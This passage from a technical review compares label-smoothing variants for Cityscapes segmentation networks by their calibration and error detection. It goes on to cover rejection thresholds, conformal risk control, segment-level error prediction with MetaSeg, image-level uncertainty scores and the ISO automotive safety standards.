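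$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.16 & 0.09 \\ 0.16 & 1 & 0.16 \\ 0.09 & 0.16 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The target for a class is the summed weight of the pixels with that label, divided by the total weight of 2. A pixel surrounded by its own class keeps a hard label. A road pixel on a straight kerb has three sidewalk neighbours, one beside it and two at the corners, so its targets are 0.83 for road and 0.17 for sidewalk. An isolated pixel, which is probably an annotation mistake, has a target of 0.5 for its own label, and the other 0.5 goes to the labels around it.

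If several people have annotated an image, Islam and Glocker soften each annotation and average the results. This would capture real disagreement among annotators, which improved the language model in Kohli's experiment, but nearly all Cityscapes images have only one annotation.

Islam and Glocker tested the method on medical scans of brain tumours, kidney tumours, the prostate and lung nodules. Murugesan, Adiga Vasudeva and colleagues (2024), in *Neighbor-Aware Calibration of Segmentation Networks with Penalty-Based Constraints*, later included it in a comparison on six medical datasets, two of which come from the same challenges. The two papers disagree about whether it calibrates better than uniform smoothing with α = 0.1:

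| Data and paper | ECE, uniform | ECE, spatially varying |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, Islam and Glocker | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Brain tumours, Murugesan and colleagues | 0.112 | 0.146 |
| Kidney tumours, Islam and Glocker | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| Kidney tumours, Murugesan and colleagues | 0.122 | 0.163 |

The networks and data splits differ, so neither result is necessarily wrong. But if the ranking of two methods can reverse on the same kind of scan, it is risky to assume that either ranking holds for street scenes.

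Murugesan and colleagues also show that spatially varying smoothing amounts to ordinary cross-entropy plus a term that pulls the predicted probabilities towards the mix of classes around the pixel. They object that the strength of this term cannot be adjusted separately. Their own method makes it an explicit penalty on the logits:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{hard}} + \lambda \sum_k |\tau_k - v_k|,$$

where $\tau_k$ is the proportion of class $k$ in the surrounding patch and λ sets the strength. Inside a road, the penalty pulls the road logit towards 1 and all the others towards 0.

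This neighbour-aware penalty had the lowest ECE on five of the six datasets and usually the best segmentation too. The comparison with ordinary training is less clear, because the baseline combined cross-entropy with a Dice loss, and Wang and colleagues note that Dice losses are known to produce poorly calibrated models. Neither medical study includes a risk-coverage curve.

### Penalising the largest logit

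Uniform smoothing keeps penalising the gaps between logits however small they are. Liu and colleagues propose margin-based smoothing, which tolerates gaps up to a margin $m$:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{hard}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; v_{\max} - v_k - m\bigr)$$

They set λ to 0.1 and chose $m = 10$ for segmentation, so the penalty acts only on classes whose logits are more than 10 below the predicted class's, which means they get less than about 1/22,000 of its probability. Uniform smoothing at α = 0.2 has its lowest loss at a logit gap of only about 4.3.

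Liu and colleagues tested segmentation only on PASCAL VOC. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the ECE was 8.3% with hard labels, 9.4% with uniform smoothing and 7.9% with margin-based smoothing, and the mIoU was about 71% with all three. However, Murugesan and colleagues found that on medical scans, margin-based smoothing with $m = 5$ had a higher ECE than uniform smoothing on five of the six datasets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly investigated how their method behaves when the test images differ from the training images.

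MaxSup is the alternative most directly aimed at confident errors. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, derived it from the split of the smoothing loss described earlier, and it replaces the annotated class's logit with the largest one:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{hard}} + \alpha\,(v_{\max} - \bar v)$$

MaxSup and uniform smoothing penalise the same logit when the prediction is right, so their losses are the same. When the prediction is wrong, MaxSup penalises the wrongly predicted class, while uniform smoothing penalises the correct one.

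The table gives each recipe's gradient on the road logit of the kerb pixel, where the network predicts road with a probability of 0.85. A positive gradient means that training lowers the logit. A larger difference between the columns means that training does more to separate wrong predictions from right ones.

| Training loss | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | −0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
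| Uniform smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Boundary smoothing, α = 0.5, at an outline | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Spatially varying smoothing, at a straight outline | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Neighbour-aware penalty, λ = 0.1, inside an object | −0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Margin-based smoothing, $m = 10$ | −0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| MaxSup, α = 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The three penalties keep the full difference. The two methods that soften labels near outlines reduce it there more than uniform smoothing does, but leave it unchanged inside objects. If the uneven push explains why smoothing does harm, MaxSup and the other penalties should therefore avoid much of that harm.

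That prediction is untested, and there is a reason to doubt it for MaxSup. MaxSup and uniform smoothing are the same loss when a network labels every training pixel correctly, so MaxSup can make a difference only through errors during training. It did make a difference on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 reached 77.7% accuracy with MaxSup, 76.9% with smoothing and 76.4% with hard labels. MaxSup also preserved more of the variation within each class than smoothing did. On validation images, a measure of this variation was 0.331 with hard labels, 0.300 with MaxSup and 0.254 with smoothing. If tight clusters hide errors, the extra variation should also make errors easier to catch.

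Zhou and colleagues did not measure error detection, and their segmentation test varied only the pretraining. They took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet in different ways and fine-tuned them on ADE20K with the same ordinary cross-entropy. The mIoU was 42.1% for the baseline, 42.4% after pretraining with smoothing and 42.8% after pretraining with MaxSup. Nobody has yet published a test of how well a Cityscapes network trained with MaxSup ranks errors.

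### Pasting patches and keeping hard labels

CutMix cuts a random rectangle out of one training image and pastes it into another. In image classification, where each image has one label, CutMix must also mix the labels. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog by area gets a soft label of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

In segmentation, the labels can be pasted along with the pixels. If $M$ is 1 where a pixel comes from image A and 0 where it comes from image B, the new label map is

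$$\tilde y = M \odot y_A + (1-M) \odot y_B,$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Every pixel comes from exactly one image and keeps that image's hard label. The scene becomes stranger, but no target becomes softer. MixUp has no such version, because it blends the two images at every pixel.

In August 2026, Landgraf and Ulrich published a study of CutMix on Cityscapes. They trained DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer, each with three encoder sizes, for 250 epochs with and without CutMix. All networks used ordinary cross-entropy and the same random scaling, flipping and cropping. The CutMix versions also applied pasting with 50% probability.

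The paper's formula mixes labels by area, as in classification, but its example image shows pasted patches. Applied literally, the formula would give pixels soft labels, so anyone reproducing the study should check how the code builds the labels.

The table shows results on clear images. The value before each arrow is without CutMix, and the value after it is with CutMix. The last column gives the share of wrong pixels that fall in the more uncertain half of each image.

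| Network | mIoU | ECE | Errors in the uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-34 | 74.3% → 74.3% | 3.3% → 2.7% | 73.1% → 83.8% |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 77.4% → 75.4% | 3.4% → 3.3% | 79.7% → 84.8% |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-152 | 76.2% → 77.4% | 3.4% → 3.4% | 77.7% → 81.7% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 65.8% → 68.8% | 3.4% → 3.4% | 71.3% → 80.7% |
| SegFormer-B3 | 75.9% → 77.1% | 3.2% → 3.4% | 70.7% → 75.8% |
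| SegFormer-B5 | 78.8% → 77.3% | 2.7% → 3.3% | 76.6% → 72.1% |

CutMix raised the share of errors caught in five of the six networks, including the ResNet-101 version, which lost two points of mIoU. In that network, the share of all pixels that were both wrong and in the certain half fell from about 3.5% to about 2.7%, so the improvement didn't come just from adding errors that are easy to catch.

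SegFormer-B5 is the exception and gets worse on every measure. Landgraf and Ulrich attribute this to which saved version of the network they evaluated, since its averages over the whole training run were better with CutMix. They kept that version to treat all networks alike. Their explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the other results. If the choice of saved version can make a result 4.5 points worse, it could also account for the gains of four or five points in three of the five improved networks. The gains of nine and eleven points for the two smallest networks are harder to explain that way.

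The calculation probably counted void pixels as errors, as in this research group's earlier studies, since it implies that the ResNet-101 network got about 17% of pixels wrong. Part of the gain may therefore come from greater uncertainty about regions with no correct label.

Landgraf and Ulrich also tested the networks, without retraining, on Cityscapes images with three densities of artificial fog. They report that CutMix improved calibration and uncertainty in most cases and made little difference to accuracy. In the densest fog, adding CutMix changed the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ from 58.5% to 56.5% with ResNet-101 and from 57.3% to 60.5% with ResNet-152.

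They conclude that CutMix does not cause the poor uncertainty estimates of semi-supervised networks such as UniMatchV2, which also use it. This is slightly overstated, because their patches had human labels. Semi-supervised training also pastes patches that the network has labelled itself, and copying the network's confident mistakes into more scenes could have a different effect.

### Smoothing in the backbone's pretraining

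Even if a segmentation network is trained only on hard labels, its encoder, or backbone, may have been pretrained with label smoothing. Most networks start from a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Xia and colleagues point out that public collections such as torchvision and timm use training recipes chosen for accuracy, which often include smoothing. Wang and colleagues, for example, took all their backbones from timm, so even their hard-label networks may have had some exposure to smoothing.

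Whether this harms error detection after fine-tuning is unknown. The evidence covers only accuracy, and the effect on accuracy depends on how much of the backbone is retrained. Zhou and colleagues froze ImageNet backbones and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 81.4% after pretraining with hard labels, 74.6% with label smoothing and 81.0% with MaxSup, so smoothing had removed information that the new layer needed. When they fine-tuned on ADE20K, the smoothed backbone did slightly better than the hard-label one. Fine-tuning can evidently recover the lost accuracy, but the ranking of errors could still be worse.

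Segmentation recipes often use a lower learning rate for the backbone, which may preserve more of the effects of pretraining. Label smoothing in pretraining may have contributed to the weak error detection that de Jorge and colleagues found in newer networks on daytime Cityscapes images, but this remains a conjecture.

A direct test would be to pretrain one backbone with hard labels and another with smoothed labels, fine-tune both on Cityscapes with hard labels, and compare their risk-coverage curves over several runs. Zhou and colleagues already have such a pair for ADE20K, so only the risk-coverage curves would still need to be computed.

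### Which recipe to use

Hard labels are the best default for training a Cityscapes network when its errors must be caught. In the only direct comparison, training with hard labels gave slightly better error ranking than label smoothing with normalisation, and it requires no extra tuning afterwards. Pasting patches with their hard labels is worth trying as an addition. MaxSup is the most interesting untested option, but anyone who uses it should also train a hard-label network.

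Smoothing followed by normalisation is defensible when a smoothed network already exists and retraining is too expensive, or when smoothing clearly improves accuracy on the task, as it did on ImageNet. The gain on Cityscapes was too small to count as clear. The normalised network should be compared with a hard-label one, if available, on labelled images not used to choose $p$.

For a downloaded model, it helps to record:

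- the value of α in segmentation training and in the backbone's pretraining, including any default in the code
- whether either stage used MixUp or CutMix, and whether each pixel kept a hard label
- whether the loss included a Dice or Jaccard term
- the exact weight file, since the same architecture may be available with weights from several recipes
- the AURC on one's own labelled images, with the MSP and with normalised logits

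If the training code is not available, α should be recorded as unknown rather than zero. A large improvement from normalisation would be a hint that the model was trained with smoothing, though other techniques could produce the same result.

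## Setting a rejection threshold and using it in a vehicle

However the network was trained, a car needs a threshold before it can reject any pixels. To set one, we choose a maximum error rate for the accepted pixels, find the highest coverage on the risk-coverage curve that meets this limit, and use the uncertainty score at that point. Xia and colleagues suggest doing this on held-out images, and give a risk of 1% as an example for systems that can tolerate few failures.

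### Choosing on some images and checking on others

We can choose the threshold on 100 of the 500 Cityscapes validation images and check it on the other 400, the same split that Xia and colleagues used for logit normalisation. The risk on the 100 images will tend to look too low, because we picked the threshold to suit them. If the risk on the 400 is too high and we adjust the threshold to lower it, those images are no longer an independent check and we need new ones.

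A random split also puts images from the same city on both sides. Assigning each city to only one side gives a better estimate of how the threshold will work on unfamiliar streets.

The precision of the check depends mainly on the number of images. Suppose the risk $r$ varies between images with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and we sample $m$ accepted pixels at random from each of $n$ images. The standard error of the average risk is then about

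$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\sigma^2 + \frac{r(1-r)}{m}\Bigr)} .$$

With a risk of 1%, a $\sigma$ of 2 percentage points, 100 images and 5,000 pixels per image, this gives 0.2005 points. Using two million pixels per image lowers it only to 0.2000 points, while using 400 images halves it. With 100 images, a measured risk of 1% is therefore compatible with a true risk of 0.6% or 1.4%.

Conformal risk control, the method behind Mossina's heatmaps, builds a safety margin into the threshold. It needs a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The risk does not qualify, because rejecting correct pixels raises the error rate among the rest. The share of an image's pixels that are both wrong and accepted does qualify. If $L_i(\tau)$ is this share in image $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the limit, we choose the loosest threshold $\tau$ for which

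$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\Bigr) \le \varepsilon .$$

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) uses the same rule to limit the share of an object's pixels that a network misses. The added 1 stands for a future image in which every pixel is wrong and accepted. For a limit of 1%, the average loss on the calibration images can be at most 0.75% with 400 images and 0.01% with 100.

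With fewer than 99 images, even rejecting every pixel would not satisfy the rule. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the minimum as $1/\varepsilon - 1$ images for a limit of $\varepsilon$ and a loss of at most 1. A limit of 0.1% therefore needs 999 images, about twice as many as Cityscapes has for validation. More pixels per image would not reduce this number.

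The guarantee covers the average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration images, so it no longer holds in fog, at night or in another country. It also allows poor results in rare scenes if results in common ones are good. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this by grouping images by features of the annotation, such as the area or perimeter of a class, and controlling the average risk over the groups. A separate limit for each group would be stricter, but a group of 50 images cannot support a limit below about 2%.

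An uncertain pixel can also keep more than one label. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which inputs to accept and another to decide how many classes to include in each accepted prediction. If a kerb pixel is labelled "road or sidewalk", a cautious planner can treat it as sidewalk, which is more useful than no label.

### Why a threshold doesn't transfer between networks

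Suppose a hard-label network works well when we accept pixels with an MSP of at least 0.9. If we replace it with a network trained at α = 0.2, the target for the annotated class is only 0.81. If the new network fitted this target exactly, its MSP would never reach 0.9, and the old threshold would reject every pixel.

If both networks fitted their targets exactly, an MSP of $p$ in the first would correspond to $0.8p + 0.0105$ in the second:

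| Threshold, hard labels | Equivalent threshold, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.411 |
| 0.90 | 0.731 |
| 0.99 | 0.803 |
| 0.999 | 0.810 |

Real networks do not fit exactly, which is also why smoothing harms the ranking, so this conversion cannot replace a new calibration. Choosing the smoothed network's threshold to match the old coverage is not enough either, because more of the accepted pixels are likely to be wrong.

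The table also shows that the strict thresholds are very close together after smoothing. This can cause problems if the car's computer stores probabilities in half precision, where neighbouring values near 0.8 are about 0.0005 apart. In the earlier example, where a smoothed network had 60% of its pixels between 0.80 and 0.81, each step of the threshold would change the coverage by about three percentage points.

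Normalised logits need their own threshold because they are not probabilities. It is also safest to set a new threshold after retraining the network or changing its temperature or input size.

### A thin band or a block of sidewalk

At 95% coverage, a system rejects 5% of the 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes image, or about 105,000. These could form five-pixel-wide outlines around 30 cars that each measure 200 by 150 pixels, or a single block of sidewalk 324 pixels on each side.

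Suppose the camera has a focal length of 2,200 pixels, so that one metre facing the camera covers 220 pixels at a distance of 10 metres. At that distance, the band is 2.3 centimetres wide and the block is 1.5 metres wide. A planner that keeps a normal safety margin hardly needs the pixels in the band, but without those in the block it cannot determine whether an area almost as wide as a car is drivable.

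The difference is just as large if the 105,000 pixels are errors that the threshold accepted. Errors in the band shift object outlines by a few centimetres, while errors in the block can make a stretch of sidewalk look like road.

The danger of an error depends on more than its size. Labelling a large area of building as vegetation may have no effect on the car's path. A person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 50 metres away, covers at most about 1,650 pixels, or 0.08% of the image, but a car at 50 km/h would reach them in 3.6 seconds.

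Label smoothing may affect which pixels the system rejects. If a smoothed network's uncertainty is concentrated near object boundaries, as on Xia and colleagues' rank maps, most of the 5% of pixels it rejects could lie in thin bands along those boundaries, and it could accept a block of pixels it has mislabelled. A network trained on hard labels might reject part of that block at the same coverage.

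### Judging whole segments

A planner deals with objects and surfaces, so it makes sense to judge connected regions instead of single pixels. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this, later called MetaSeg. Rottmann and Reese also judge connected regions when they search for annotation mistakes.

MetaSeg treats each connected group of pixels with the same predicted class as a segment. For each segment, it calculates the size, the ratio of size to boundary length, and the averages of the entropy, the margin between the top two probabilities, and the probability of each class. It handles the boundary and the interior separately, because uncertainty is usually high at the boundary even when the segment is correct. High uncertainty in the interior, or a ragged outline, is a stronger sign of an error.

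A logistic regression then uses these numbers to estimate whether the segment overlaps any annotated region of its class, and a linear regression uses them to estimate the segment's intersection over union (IoU). Both need annotated images only for training.

The table shows Cityscapes results from *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, a review by Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues. AUROC measures how well the method separates segments with no overlap from the rest. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in IoU that the estimate explains.

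| Network | AUROC, entropy only | AUROC, all inputs | $R^2$, entropy only | $R^2$, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, Xception65 | 77.9% | 87.7% | 49.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepLabV3+, MobilenetV2 | 76.7% | 86.8% | 49.1% | 81.5% |

Much of the improvement comes from the sizes and shapes of the segments. Rottmann and Schubert, in *Uncertainty Measures and Prediction Quality Rating*, extended the method to 61 inputs and reached an AUROC of 87.4% with the linear model, but size and shape alone gave 84.4%. Uncertainty mattered more for estimating the IoU, where adding the other inputs to size and shape raised $R^2$ from 67.8% to 81.7%.

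Geometry works so well partly because the network produces many false segments. Excluding segments too thin to have an interior, MobilenetV2 predicted about 85 per image, and 42% of these overlapped no annotated region of their class. MetaSeg is therefore well suited to removing small, ragged false objects.

MetaSeg is poorly suited to catching the mislabelled sidewalk. If the network labels the block of sidewalk as road, the block merges with the real road next to it into one large segment. With 700,000 pixels of real road and 105,000 of sidewalk, the segment has an IoU of 0.87. Even if MetaSeg estimated this value perfectly, it would still rate the segment as good. Catching the block requires dividing large segments into smaller areas, such as the strip in front of the car.

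False segments often flicker from frame to frame, so video can also help identify them. Rottmann and colleagues tracked segments over up to ten previous frames of street video from Karlsruhe. Compared with a linear model on single frames, AUROC rose by 5.0 points and $R^2$ by 5.6 points. Some of this gain came from using stronger models instead of linear ones, and the model with the best AUROC benefited less from the extra frames.

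MetaSeg cannot flag a person whom the network has missed entirely, because there is no predicted segment to judge. To reduce such misses, the review proposes a decision rule that divides each class's probability by the class's share of training pixels and picks the largest result. Suppose road covers 35% of training pixels and people cover 1%. A pixel with a probability of 0.85 for road and 0.05 for person scores 2.4 for road and 5 for person, so the rule chooses person. The rule misses fewer rare objects but produces more false alarms.

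Label smoothing can break this rule. Even for a pixel that is certainly road, a perfectly fitted smoothed network gives road a probability of 0.81 and motorcycle 0.0105. If motorcycles cover 0.1% of training pixels, road scores 2.3 and motorcycle scores 10.5, so the rule labels open road as motorcycle. Subtracting 0.0105 from every probability and dividing by 0.8 would correct this for a perfect fit, but the rule needs to be tested again with a real network.

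### Combining pixels into a score for the image

A vehicle can use a single score for each image to decide when to hand over control or which images to save for inspection. This score is usually the average uncertainty over all pixels. Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Better than Average* that the average doesn't show where the uncertain pixels are.

If the 105,000 pixels have an uncertainty of 1 and all others 0, the average over the whole image is 0.05 for both the band and the block. The highest average within any 100-by-100-pixel patch is 1 for the block, but only 0.05 for the band where one straight section crosses the patch.

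Averaging only the pixels above a fixed threshold has a different flaw, because the score can fall when the network becomes less certain. With a threshold of 0.5, two pixels with uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.9. If the second pixel's uncertainty rises to 0.6, the score falls to 0.75.

Guarino and colleagues propose measuring how much of the total uncertainty lies in clusters, along edges or in areas of high local variation. They also combine several scores by fitting a probability distribution to the scores of ordinary images, then flagging images whose combination of scores is unlikely under that distribution.

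They tested these methods in ten settings, mostly medical and biological. In six of them, the plain average was close to random at detecting images unlike the training data. It did comparatively well in the street-scene test, where the task was to detect that Cityscapes photographs were unfamiliar to a network trained on video game scenes. Overall uncertainty was higher on the photographs. It was also more diffuse, so the edge measure separated the photographs from the game scenes especially well.

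The plain average also ranked last overall at finding badly segmented images, but again it did better on street scenes, where confident failures were rare. No method was best everywhere. The combined score was a robust choice, but it needs a large, representative set of ordinary images. All these methods start from the same pixel scores, so if a smoothed network assigns high confidence to a mislabelled block, combining the scores differently will not expose the error.

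Borges and colleagues designed a score for a single object mask, the Soft Dice Confidence. If $\hat p_j$ is the probability of the class at pixel $j$ and $\hat y_j$ is 1 where the network predicts that class and 0 elsewhere, the score is

$$\text{SDC} = \frac{2\sum_j \hat p_j \hat y_j}{\sum_j (\hat p_j + \hat y_j)} .$$

Soft Dice Confidence estimates the Dice score of the predicted mask and ignores background that the network confidently excludes. Suppose the distant person's 1,650 pixels have a probability of 0.6 and all other pixels have 0. The average MSP over the image is 0.9997, so nothing looks wrong, but the Soft Dice Confidence is only 0.75. If the person's pixels have a probability of 0.95 instead, the Soft Dice Confidence rises to 0.97.

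Borges and colleagues prove that the score is close to optimal if the probabilities are correct and the pixels are independent given the image. On six medical tasks, the score outperformed the others that need no tuning. They did not test it on street scenes, where it would have to be computed separately for each class. A frame in which the network predicts no people gets a score of 0 for "person", whether the street is empty of people or the network has missed someone.

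Label smoothing also distorts this score. With α = 0.2, a perfectly fitted network gives "person" a probability of 0.0105 at each of the two million background pixels, which adds about 22,000 to the denominator. A flawless mask of the distant person then scores 0.11, while a flawless mask of 105,000 pixels scores 0.81. The score would depend mostly on the person's size unless we first removed the smoothing from the probabilities.

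### What the safety standards say

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that can occur even when no component has failed, for example because a system perceives its surroundings incorrectly. ISO notes that this is particularly relevant to machine learning.

The standard describes a chain of causes that fits the sidewalk example. A kerb that looks like road would be the triggering condition. It exposes a performance insufficiency, the network's limited ability to tell kerb from road. The wrong label is an output insufficiency, which can contribute to hazardous behaviour, such as steering onto the sidewalk.

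The standard's examples of acceptable risk apply to the whole vehicle. An acceptance criterion could be one accident per X kilometres, and a validation target could be Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. The standard also defines a fallback, in which the driver or the system responds to a detected insufficiency by taking over the driving task or bringing the vehicle to a lower-risk state. An uncertainty threshold could help trigger the fallback.

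*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI. It covers AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it could apply to both a segmentation network and a learned monitor such as MetaSeg. It has subclauses on safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and on "metrics, measurements and threshold design".

However, its introduction says that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the product or the development process. Developers have to make a safety argument for their own project. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the document recommends deriving AI safety requirements from sources such as the vehicle's safety requirements, the range of expected inputs, safety analyses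 and problems found in operation. It leaves the vehicle-level hazard analysis to other standards.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this division of work. It argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, but that no one has done this for cars that drive themselves but need a driver ready to take over.

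A pixel error rate is hard to translate into a vehicle safety target. A target might allow a car one dangerous manoeuvre per million kilometres because of its segmentation network. At 50 km/h and ten images per second, the car processes about 720 million images over that distance. With full coverage and a risk of 1%, each image contains about 21,000 wrong pixels on average. To relate these pixel errors to the target, we would need to know how often wrong pixels form a region in the car's path, how long the region persists, and how often the other sensors also miss the problem. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) reports an urgent need for research that relates the performance of AI models to the safety of the whole system.

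Both documents may change. A new version of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, and ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

No published study appears to have measured how label smoothing affects a vehicle's behaviour. Researchers could test this in a driving simulator by running the same planner with a hard-label network, a smoothed one and a normalised one. Each network would need its own threshold, set to the same tolerated risk. The test would have to count unnecessary stops as well as dangerous manoeuvres, because a car can avoid most errors by rejecting nearly every prediction.
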